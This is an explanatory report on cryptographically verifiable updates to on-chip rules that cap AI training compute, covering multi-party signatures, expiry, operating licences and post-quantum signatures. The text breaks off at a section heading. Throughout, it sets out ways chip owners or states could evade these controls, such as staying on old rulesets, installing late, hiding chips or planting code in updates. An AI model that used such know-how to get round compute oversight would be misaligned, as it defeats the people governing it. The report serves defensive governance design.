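# Time-locked cryptographic governance: making updates to AI compute rules verifiable

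## What are compute rules, and why must changes to them be verifiable?

In this report, compute rules are limits or reporting duties on the use of the specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence. A rule might cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. Governments normally write such rules into law and enforce them through paperwork, inspections and penalties. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has been developing an alternative in which each chip stores the rules in machine-readable form and applies them itself. Those rules will need to change long after the chips have left the factory. A rival state or company has little reason to accept a change unless it can check who approved it, when they approved it, when it takes effect and whether everyone else received the same one.

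### Why chips, and what a rule could say

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) argues for using chips as a point of control because training a leading model takes huge numbers of accelerator chips, and their supply chain runs through very few firms. The paper also argues that chips could take the place of inspectors between rival states. Within one country, a cloud company can report on how its customers use their chips, but rival states rarely have an inspector whom both would let into their AI programmes. A chip could instead check its own workload and reveal only whether the work complied.

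Politicians and chipmakers have started with a related but more limited idea, checking where a chip is. Nvidia said in late 2026 that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on advanced AI chips. It has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but is not law.

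Rules on the chip could also govern what it computes. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that opened the published discussion, lists limits on the size of a training run and of its dataset, a licence requirement for large computations, compulsory safety tests during large runs, and encryption that lets a trained model run only on approved chips. Some aims cannot be enforced this way. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a chip scanning software for security holes does the same arithmetic whether its owner means to fix them or exploit them.

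### How a chip would apply a rule

That 2025 paper is the overview of the most developed proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The design seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary processor that all data and instructions to and from the AI chip must pass through. The guarantee processor checks the work against the installed ruleset, which consists of machine-readable rules and the firmware (low-level built-in software) that applies them. It can then block the work or sign a statement for outsiders, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train". Anyone could inspect the guarantee processor's design, but chipmakers would be unlikely to allow this for the AI chip because its design contains trade secrets.

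Without the enclosure, an owner with physical access could cut the guarantee processor out. Sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, would detect drilling or cutting. A breach would wipe the device's secret keys and could also blow large numbers of microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently ruining it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper-response circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Much of the hardware is still some way from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, places on-chip metering and hardware off-switches at the research stage.

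A cap on training is harder to apply than it sounds, since thousands of chips share the work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a way to count:

1. Each guarantee processor starts with a counter at zero and logs the operations of its own chip.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the whole log travels with the data.
3. The receiving processor adds any sources missing from its own log, and keeps the higher figure for those already there.
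4. The sum of the log is the number of operations that could have contributed to the result. If the next step would push that sum over the cap, the processor blocks it.

The log needs a separate entry for every source because a single running total would count some work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and passes it back, a running total would show 5,000 operations, although the chips performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips already exchange.

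An owner could still cheat by stopping at the cap, saving the half-trained model and feeding it into a "new" run disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose admitting outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or it is demonstrably old. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations and a compulsory wait of three months, reaching 10^27 through successive runs would take at least 30 months. So even a plain cap may depend on the chip having a reliable way to determine the date.

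### An example, and the cryptography it needs

Suppose five approvers, A to E, control the ruleset on all flexHEG chips. An approver is a state, bloc or other body whose signature counts towards accepting an update, and each update needs four of the five signatures. The chips run version 7 of the ruleset, which caps a training run at 10^26 operations. The approvers have negotiated version 8, which lowers the cap to 5 × 10^25. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach the current cap in about 58 days and the new one in about 29.

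Getting version 8 onto the chips safely depends on a few standard tools, all in wide use outside AI.

- A *hash* is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
- A *private key* is a secret number, and the *public key* that goes with it is one that the owner can hand out freely.
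- A *digital signature* is a value that the owner computes from a document's hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document.
- *Secure boot* is a check at start-up: the device runs only firmware that carries a valid signature from an authorised party.
- *Rollback protection* is a version counter in secure memory that stops a device from returning to older firmware, here from version 8 to version 7.
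- *Attestation* is a statement, signed with a key held inside the device, about which firmware and ruleset it is running.

These tools let a chip confirm that four approvers signed version 8 and that nobody has altered it since. But a signature alone does not prove when it was made, and it does not rule out another version 8 with equally valid signatures.

### Where updates go wrong

The easiest way to evade a new rule is not to install it. A company in B's territory that is halfway through a run of 8 × 10^25 operations when version 8 comes out may stay on version 7. Rollback protection doesn't prevent this, because it only blocks a return to an older ruleset. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary installation is good enough where chips only report, since the attestation shows which ruleset the report refers to, but it fails where chips have to enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International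 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that owners who are free to choose would install only the updates that give them additional options, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. Both papers therefore consider making old rulesets, or the permission to run them, expire.

Expiry also creates a danger, because if E's chips will stop without version 8, E has to accept all of it, including anything its drafters have hidden in it. Government A might write the firmware, announce only the new cap, and add a few lines that slow down a type of chip that E's companies favour. It would then need three other signatures, from partners who either collude or do not read the code closely. If the manufacturer's signature alone were enough, as is usual for consumer devices, A would need to pressure only one manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie describe a ruleset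 of this kind, aimed at a chip or model used mainly by one state, and suggest that the motive could be a political quarrel or a wish to extract technology. They also cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, so it is plausible that a technically skilled government could hide something in the rules.

In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues propose open source code, so that owners could compile the firmware themselves and compare its hash with the one the approvers signed. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who devised the concept, requires that no authority have secret control over the chips and that only openly disclosed policies restrict what an owner can run. Open code protects E only if E receives the same version that everybody else has been reading, so a common record of what the approvers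 issued matters as well as their signatures.

A state can also gain an advantage by installing an update late. Suppose A signs version 8 with the others but leaves its own chips on version 7 until B, C, D and E have updated. Rollback protection then prevents those four from returning to the old cap, while A can train at twice the new one until version 7 expires, a possibility that Aarne and Petrie raise. Removing rollback protection would fix this, but a state could then attest that its chips run version 8 and quietly return them to version 7. Regular attestation would expose late installers, but only among chips that A makes available for checking. A could report some as lost in transit, an excuse that Aarne and Petrie also foresee, and run them in a secret data centre.

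### Four meanings of "time-locked"

Most of the remedies for these problems involve time, and "time-locked" is a convenient label for them. It is not a standard term in the flexHEG reports, which are about clocks, lifetimes and licences. The label can cover four different things:

- **A rule that expires.** Version 7 might have a lifetime of three months, after which the chip locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of rules that is always permitted. This idea was part of the flexHEG proposal from the start. Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary form, in which an owner commits chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove it before the period ends.
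- **A rule with a provable date.** A timestamp would show that version 8 existed before a given moment, or that someone made it after one. The flexHEG papers touch on this. Petrie and Aarne, for example, suggest finding a hash in the history of a public blockchain (a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite) as proof that a piece of training data is old enough. Most of the machinery for dating documents comes from elsewhere.
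- **A rule that must wait.** A notice delay would hold version 8 back for, say, 30 days after the fourth signature, so that everyone could examine it first. Blockchain projects use such delays for changes to their own software. In the flexHEG design the slack belongs to the owner, who can ignore a new ruleset until the current licence runs out; nothing obliges the approvers to give notice.
- **Content that stays sealed until a date.** The method here is time-lock encryption, which cryptographers developed for other purposes. It might suit a rule that requires a safety test whose questions have to stay secret for a while. Dalrymple allows for confidential test data inside otherwise public policies, though he does not propose sealing it in this way.

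A ruleset can have one of these properties without the others. For example, version 8 could have a date that is beyond dispute and still take effect within the hour.

### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

The proposal included clocks and regular renewal from the beginning. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, describes four layers: a secure processor, the inputs it needs to judge compliance, tamper detection that can disable the chip, and a power source that works offline. The inputs include a tamper-protected real-time clock, and approvers would renew the firmware through periodic broadcasts. The memo also expresses confidence that a concerted effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

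In the interim report, dated 23 August 2024, Petrie and colleagues require a quorum, k of n authorised parties, to sign each update, and suggest an update every three months or so. They also describe a licence that states the oldest ruleset version a chip may run. Alongside the report, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, with no claim that it met the full security requirements. In a talk published in February 2025, Dalrymple wants much more frequent updates, perhaps every ten minutes, so that the system could respond to an AI emergency. He would also let a quorum change its own membership rules, and let an update permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy.

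Three longer reports, commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), followed in April 2025: an overview, a technical volume and a volume on international security. They call the secure processor the guarantee processor and widen the definition of flexHEG. The original vision was a chip that enforced a multilateral ruleset by itself, reported nothing, and had built-in restrictions on what later rulesets could contain. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judge this probably infeasible for early versions. Many safety properties are too vague for a chip to check, and nobody could justifiably trust such a device to be flawless before it had been widely used. The reports therefore treat chips that only verify and report as a full alternative to chips that enforce.

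The built-in restrictions on future rules would need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch", and a bottom layer of firmware that is correct on the first attempt, because nobody could ever update it. Even then, according to the overview, the parties with the power to set the rules might refuse to limit their own power. Early chips would therefore have no reliable internal barrier against a bad ruleset that carries the right signatures, so protection has to come from how the approvers sign and from what everyone else can see of the signing process.

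## How does a chip check that a rule change was authorised?

A chip checks that enough of the approvers signed the exact version 8 file it received, regardless of who delivered it. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this check in Algorithm 1. It adapts the way a phone accepts firmware from its manufacturer, except that the chip counts signatures from several parties instead of looking for one.

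### Counting to four

Before any update arrives, the chip already holds a list that pairs each approver's name with a public key, and the number k of signatures it requires. The update consists of a firmware file and a set of signatures, each labelled with a name. Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

1. Hash the firmware with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
2. Take the signatures one at a time. If the name is not on the list, skip the signature.
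3. If that name has already counted, skip the signature.
4. Check the signature against the firmware hash, using the public key listed for that name. If it is valid, count the name.
5. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Suppose version 8 arrives with signatures from A, B, B, F, D and E. The chip counts A and B, skips the repeated B and the unlisted F, counts D and E, and accepts the update.

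Algorithm 1 identifies duplicates by name, so if the same public key were listed under two names, its holder would get two votes. The Update Framework, an open specification for securing software updates, avoids this by deriving each key's identifier from the key itself and counting only one signature per identifier.

The signature check ends in a single yes or no, which makes it a target for physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace a device's firmware and disturb its voltage at the exact moment of the check, so that it wrongly passes. Repeating the important steps helps to expose this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes much more redundancy, with thousands of small circuits spread across the AI chip. Each one separately checks a signed licence and controls an essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. An attacker would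 have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them. Petrie designed these circuits to check licences to operate, but the same redundancy could protect the check on a new ruleset.

### What the approvers should sign

The approvers in Algorithm 1 sign only the firmware hash. Their signatures protect anything written inside the firmware, including a version number, and Petrie and Aarne discuss rollback protection elsewhere in the paper. But the pseudocode checks only the signed hash, so a chip that followed it exactly would accept version 6 again, or a file meant for a different kind of chip, if it came with four genuine signatures.

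The usual remedy in software updates is to sign a short record that holds the file's hash along with the conditions under which the file is valid. In The Update Framework, every signed record has a type, a version number and an expiry date, and the records that describe files also give their hashes and lengths. A group of rival approvers would want three more fields, which neither the framework nor Algorithm 1 prescribes: a start date, a device scope and the version of the approver list. For the example, the record might look like this:

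| Field | Entry for version 8 | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware hash and length | SHA-256 value; size in bytes | Altering the file, or tying up the chip with an endless download |
| Ruleset version | 8 | Reinstalling an older ruleset that still has genuine signatures |
| Start date | 1 March | Staying on the old cap until rivals have switched |
| Expiry date | 31 May | Freezing a chip on version 8 by withholding version 9 |
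| Device scope | All flexHEG training chips | Loading a permissive ruleset, signed for a test laboratory, onto ordinary chips |
| Approver-list version | 3 | Reusing signatures that approvers gave under a different quorum |

Chips could install version 8 in February and all switch on 1 March, but the start date alone would not stop A from staying on version 7. Version 7 must also expire that day, and A's chips need clocks that A cannot set back. The device scope also helps E detect a ruleset aimed only at its chips, because the ruleset would have to name them in a record that E can read.

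The approver-list version prevents old signatures from being reused after the approval rules change. Suppose A, B and C signed a draft that failed because it needed a fourth signature, and a year later the approvers lower the quorum to three. Without this check, anyone who kept the three old signatures could now install the failed draft, because every signature on it would be genuine. But if the draft's record gives list version 3 and the chips now use version 4, they will reject it.

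A chip would first count the signatures on the record, then compare each field with its own state, and finally hash the firmware file to confirm that it matches the record. These checks cannot detect approvers who sign two different version 8s for different audiences. Detecting that requires a shared public log.

### Four signatures or one

The approvers could instead produce one joint signature. In a threshold signature scheme, each approver holds a share of a common private key, and any four can sign together without assembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a widely studied version. The scheme comes from general cryptography, not from work on AI chips.

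The shares are points on a curve. For a quorum of four, the private key s is the value at zero of a random cubic polynomial f, computed modulo a large prime. Each approver receives the value of f at one other point. Four points determine a cubic, while three reveal nothing about its value at zero. If A, B, C and D hold the values at 1, 2, 3 and 4, then

s = 4f(1) − 6f(2) + 4f(3) − f(4).

Nobody ever works out this sum. Signing takes two rounds instead:

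1. Each approver picks secret random numbers for this signature only, and sends a coordinator public values derived from them. The coordinator circulates these along with the message. Together they determine the first half of the signature, R.
2. Each approver computes zᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢsᵢc. Here rᵢ comes from its random numbers, sᵢ is its share of the key, λᵢ is its coefficient in the sum above (4, −6, 4 or −1), and c is a hash of R, the group's public key and the message. The coordinator adds up the four results to get the second half, z.

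The terms λᵢsᵢ add up to s, so the total is z = r + sc, where r is the sum of the rᵢ. A single signer who held the whole key would also compute r + sc, so the chip can check the result as an ordinary signature.

A joint signature requires less storage and computation on the chip. With Ed25519, a common scheme that FROST supports, the chip would store one 32-byte public key and check one 64-byte signature. Separate signatures would require five stored keys, four checks and 256 bytes of signatures, but even that would take up little of the chip. Petrie estimates that a compact circuit for checking ECDSA, another common scheme, needs about 40,000 transistors, and one circuit can check four signatures in turn. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors. The saving would matter more in Petrie's off-switch, where 10,000 circuits might each have to store every approver's key.

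The two methods differ far more in what outsiders can learn. Separate signatures show that A, B, D and E approved version 8, while a FROST signature shows only that at least four of the five took part. If someone later finds hidden code in the firmware, E will want to know which governments approved it. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving somebody signed is trivial, since the signature is the proof, but proving somebody did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds their key. With a threshold signature such as FROST, the signature doesn't prove that a particular government signed either.

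Setting up the shares is also awkward among rivals. Either a trusted dealer creates the whole key and hands out the pieces, and could keep a copy, or the approvers generate the key jointly. Connolly and colleagues leave that choice to the users. They also warn that a single participant can spoil a signing attempt with a malformed contribution, although the coordinator can identify the culprit and try again without it. Replacing an approver requires switching the chips to a new group key, because former members who kept their old shares could otherwise still sign together. For five mutually suspicious approvers and an update every few months, separate signatures look like the better choice, because they add only a fraction of a second per update and leave a public record of who signed.

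### Changing the quorum

The number of signatures required could depend on how risky a change is. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to a parameter within a set range might need fewer signatures. For example, the five approvers could let any three of them move the training cap between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but require four for any change to the firmware. Version 8, which changes one number, would then need only three signatures. The chip would have to determine the category itself by comparing the new ruleset with the old one. If it relied on a label in the update, three approvers could get a firmware change accepted by labelling it as a parameter change.

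The most sensitive changes are those to the approver list or the quorum. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues let each update alter both for later updates. This flexibility is useful because states merge, fall out and lose keys, but it would also let four approvers remove the fifth, or lower the quorum to one, in a single step. A mistake could be just as damaging. If an update listed the wrong public keys for two approvers, only three of the five could produce signatures that the chips accept. No later update could then get the four signatures it needs, including one to correct the list.

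The Update Framework handles this with a rule that flexHEG could borrow. Its top-level file, called root, lists the trusted keys and thresholds. A new root file needs enough signatures under both the old list and the new one. In the specification's example, the first root file has a threshold of two and the second a threshold of three, so the second needs two signatures from keys in the first file and three from keys in the second. If F replaced E among the five approvers and the quorum stayed at four, the new list would need four signatures from A to E and four from A, B, C, D and F. The signatures under the old list authorise the change, and those under the new list show that it has a working quorum, which rules out the lockout just described. A to D could meet both conditions without F, so a cautious group might also require any newcomer to sign.

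Devices must also take the root files in order, with no gaps. A chip that spent a year in a warehouse with root file 3 installed has to fetch files 4, 5 and 6 and check each against the one before it. It can ignore the expiry dates of files 4 and 5, but not that of file 6, the latest. Somebody has to keep every old file available for as long as such chips exist. An attacker who controls the chip's connection can withhold newer files, but only until the latest one the chip has seen expires.

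None of this helps if thieves obtain a full quorum of root keys. The Update Framework advises its users to choose a threshold that makes this extremely unlikely, because recovery would require replacing the keys outside the update system, and it is safest to assume that attackers already control the affected machines. A laptop owner can wipe the disk and start again, but there may be no way to replace the keys on a chip in a sealed enclosure that destroys itself when opened.

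### The arithmetic of theft and loss

A higher quorum protects against stolen keys and increases the damage from lost ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that over some period each of the five keys has a 5% chance of theft and a separate 5% chance of loss, and that what happens to one key has no bearing on the others. With a quorum of four, thieves need at least four keys:

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%.

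Losses block all updates once two keys have gone, because only three remain:

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%.

The same calculation for every possible quorum gives:

| Signatures required | Thieves can forge an update | Losses block all updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

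Requiring four signatures instead of three makes forgery about 39 times less likely and a blockage about 20 times more likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens during a blockage. A blockage is a nuisance if old rulesets stay in force, but if they expire, it could halt every chip or reduce it to the baseline ruleset. An adversary might want this outcome. Petrie lists the deliberate destruction of keys as an attack and recommends encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

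Refusing to sign has the same effect as losing a key. If E refuses to sign version 8, losing any of the other four keys would block it, and the chance of that is 18.5%. A quorum of four therefore tolerates one lost key or one dissenter, but not both.

### Three genuine signatures on the wrong transaction

The 0.003% figure depends on the keys failing independently. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how badly that assumption can fail. Bybit kept much of its money in a wallet that required three authorised people to sign every transaction. Attackers took more than $1.4 billion from it, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

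The attackers obtained valid signatures without stealing the signers' keys. They compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose web page Bybit's staff used to prepare and approve transactions, and inserted a few lines of code into that page. The code activated only for Bybit. When one of Bybit's signers tried to approve a routine transfer, the code swapped in a different operation, collected the signature, and restored the original details. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers probably saw the intended transfer on the web page. Their signing devices would have received the substituted operation, but mostly as long strings of characters that few people could tell apart from a normal request.

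The operation they signed replaced the wallet's program code with the attackers' own, so the three-signature rule no longer applied. A malicious ruleset could do the same to a chip, because an update can change the firmware that counts signatures.

A single compromised computer thus defeated all three signers, and a fourth who used the same web page would probably have signed too. If there is a 1% chance that attackers compromise a tool that all the approvers share, the chance of a forged update is at least 1% however many approvals are required, more than 300 times the chance calculated for independent thefts. Governments that approve an update every three months have more time to check it than exchange staff who move money routinely, and they have stronger reasons to distrust one another's software. But somebody has to compile the firmware and circulate it for signature, and all five would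 find it convenient to rely on the same supplier.

Rivas and colleagues suggest several measures that might have prevented the theft. A wallet limited to the few operations Bybit needed could have shown each transaction in readable form on the signing device, and a separate service could have compared each transaction with a fixed policy. Both ideas also apply to chips. An approver's signing device could display the record's fields in plain words, including the new cap, and reject anything that alters the signature check itself unless the operator has chosen that category. Tiered approval also helps, because a person can read a change confined to one number in full. FROST doesn't solve the problem, since its coordinator picks the message. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants validate what they sign to avoid endorsing arbitrary messages.

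### Checking the binary

Even if the fields are readable, approvers receive the firmware itself as a binary, the machine instructions that the chip runs. People review source code, and the binary could contain something that the source does not. Petrie and colleagues propose that chip owners compile the open source code themselves. This would rule out such a mismatch, but only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source always yields exactly the same binary.

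Ordinary software often fails this test for trivial reasons. Compilers may embed the time of the build, the name of a folder or the order in which the disk happened to list the files, and any such difference changes the hash. Developers make a build reproducible by removing these accidents and fixing the exact version of every tool. Each approver can then follow the same procedure:

1. Review the source code of version 8 and record its hash.
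2. Compile it on a machine that the approver controls, with the agreed tools.
3. Hash the resulting binary and compare the value with the one in the update record.
4. Sign the record only if the two match.

With this procedure, if an attacker tampered with A's build machine, B, C, D and E could not reproduce A's binary and would refuse to sign. This gives the approvers much of the independence that Bybit's signers lacked. The procedure does not detect malicious code in the source, and if all five approvers used the same tampered compiler, they would get the same bad binary and their hashes would match. To guard against a tampered compiler, approvers can each build the compiler from its own source code, starting from different older compilers, and check that the results match.

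### Signatures that outlast quantum computers

All five keys would also fail together if somebody broke the mathematics behind them. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, note that a large enough quantum computer could break all the public-key cryptography then in use. Its owner could compute the five private keys from the public keys stored on every chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore call for quantum-resistant signatures, and add that AI might speed up the arrival of quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will deprecate the two main older families, RSA and elliptic curves, by 2030, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. FROST, ECDSA and Ed25519 all use elliptic curves, and chips designed now could easily still be running in 2030.

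NIST has standardised several replacements. ML-DSA, defined in the standard FIPS 204, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS, which NIST approved in its publication SP 800-208, and SLH-DSA rely only on hash functions. All of them produce larger signatures than elliptic curves do:

| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Signature | Public key |
|---|---|---|---|
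| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-DSA | Structured lattices | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes | 1,312 to 2,592 bytes |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures per key | Hash functions | about 1,450 bytes | 56 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes or more | 32 bytes or more |

These sizes hardly matter for a guarantee processor, because four of the largest ML-DSA signatures total less than 19 kilobytes. Signatures of this size would be harder for Petrie's thousands of tiny circuits to handle.

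LMS has a different drawback, which is its fixed supply of one-time keys. Each signature uses one up, and using the same key twice can enable an attacker to forge signatures. A supply of 1,024 would last 256 years at one update every three months, but only about a week at the ten-minute intervals that Dalrymple has suggested. SP 800-208 also forbids signers to copy the private key out of its hardware module, because a restored backup might reuse a one-time key. An approver therefore couldn't rely on ordinary backups to protect against loss, and would need spare modules that hold different keys.

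Two results from 2026 affect the choice. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. For the smallest version, a test target, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, which takes under four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). The versions meant for real use remained out of reach, but by a much smaller margin. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 operations to 2^108. Finding the attack took the model about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the day after the disclosure, as ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* recounts.

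The second result is a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA, which Anthropic published on 30 November with machine-checked proofs. At the key sizes in use, the algorithm is much slower than existing attacks, and it beats earlier methods only at far larger sizes. Anthropic still rates ML-DSA among the strongest schemes available, but the findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to News' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a consortium of cryptographers, expects others to improve the attack. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant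 Encryption*.

That advice suits AI chips particularly well. A website can change its signature scheme with a software update, but the code for a chip's first check at start-up may be in memory that nobody can rewrite, and an update to replace a broken scheme would itself have to rely on that scheme. Having every approver sign each record with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme would be safer than dividing the schemes among the approvers. If A, B and C used ML-DSA while D and E used a hash-based scheme, an attacker who broke ML-DSA could forge three signatures and would need to steal only one more key. The chip would have to require both signatures from each approver, because a chip that accepted either would be only as secure as the weaker scheme. With ML-DSA at its highest security level and LMS as the hash-based scheme, four approvers' pairs of signatures would add about 24 kilobytes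 to an update. The bigger drawback is that each approver would have two keys to lose. If each key had a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that losses block all updates would rise from 2.3% to 7.8%.

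## How are old rules made to expire, and whose clock decides?

Four valid signatures allow a chip to install version 8, but they don't make its owner install it. Not updating does little harm where chips only report on their work, because each report includes the version of the ruleset the chip used. Where chips enforce the rules, an owner could stay on version 7 and keep the old cap, so version 7 has to stop working.

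Petrie and Aarne describe a compromise in which chipmakers could modify the firmware of existing chips to require occasional authorisation. The chips would still only report, but a regulator would renew the authorisation only after auditors had received evidence that recent work followed the rules. A company that trained past the cap would lose the use of its chips at the next renewal, though it would keep the model.

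### Lifetimes and operating licences

One flexHEG remedy is to write a lifetime into each update and track it with an onboard clock. Aarne and Petrie use three months as their example, but suggest the first versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could replace faulty firmware quickly. Later updates could set longer lifetimes as the firmware becomes stable, or shorter ones if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent revision.

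An update can expire a set time after installation or on a fixed date. If version 7 lasts for three months from installation, a chip that comes out of storage in June can install it then and keep the old cap until September. A fixed expiry date, such as 1 March, prevents this, but the chip then needs the correct date, whereas measuring three months from installation requires only a timer.

The other remedy is an operating licence, a separate signed message that the chip must receive periodically. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor block the AI chip if it has run too long without a licence, or if the licence requires a newer ruleset version than the one installed. If the approvers finish signing version 8 on 1 February, every licence issued after that can require at least version 8. A chip on version 7 can use up the licence it already has, but the next one will not work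 until the owner installs version 8.

Licences can be much shorter than lifetimes because renewing one requires no new firmware, and so no new code review. The approvers could also use both. Version 7 might expire after three months in any case, while weekly licences would let them retire it sooner if somebody found a flaw.

### An idea from export control

Operating licences predate flexHEG, and much of the early interest in them came from a wish to stop chip smuggling. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would tie the chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The module would also block chips with outdated firmware, so that users had to install security fixes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would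 need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

A RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, also from January 2024, divided the mechanism into the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the quantities RAND listed for metering included elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Nvidia's H100 already counts several of these, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports RAND's view that designers could adapt the counters by adding logic for limits set in a licence.

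Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that needs only new firmware. It meters clock cycles, which every chip can count and which closely track running time. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance, for example 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that allowance would last just under seven days. The chip handles it as follows:

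1. At start-up, or when the previous allowance runs out, look in memory for an unused licence.
2. Check the signature, the chip's identity number, and that the licence number is higher than any used before.
3. Permanently record the licence number and add the allowance to the meter.
4. Subtract cycles while the chip works. At zero, halt and return to step 1.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents reuse. A stolen chip would stop within days. Petrie's licence controls who can use a chip. The flexHEG papers added a minimum version, so the licence can also control which rules the chip runs.

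Intel already sells a comparable scheme, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Researchers have since proposed more ambitious uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes chip licences in a system for pausing large training runs worldwide. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would let the people affected by an AI agent decide at regular intervals whether it may continue. Each decision would be a signed licence that expires at the next one.

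### How long the old cap survives

Suppose the approvers issue 90-day licences, and the company in B's territory renews all 20,000 of its chips a few hours before the fourth approver signs version 8. It can keep operating under the old cap for almost 90 days. In that time it could train one model to the full 10^26 operations, which takes 58 days, and bring a second to about 5.5 × 10^25. Both would exceed the new cap. If owners renew on different days throughout the quarter, the average chip can run under the old cap for 45 days.

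Shorter licences reduce the amount of work that a cluster can do under the old rules:

| Licence length | Work by 20,000 chips | Work by 200,000 chips | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4 |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 12 |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 52 |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 365 |

A month is just long enough for the smaller cluster to start a new run and take it past the new cap. A week is too short, unless the run has already reached 4 × 10^25 operations. The larger cluster could start a new run and reach even the old cap within a week. The approvers would therefore have to base the licence length on the largest existing clusters, and shorten it as clusters grow.

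They could also shorten licences temporarily. When the talks on version 8 neared agreement, they could issue only weekly licences until they signed it.

### What short licences cost

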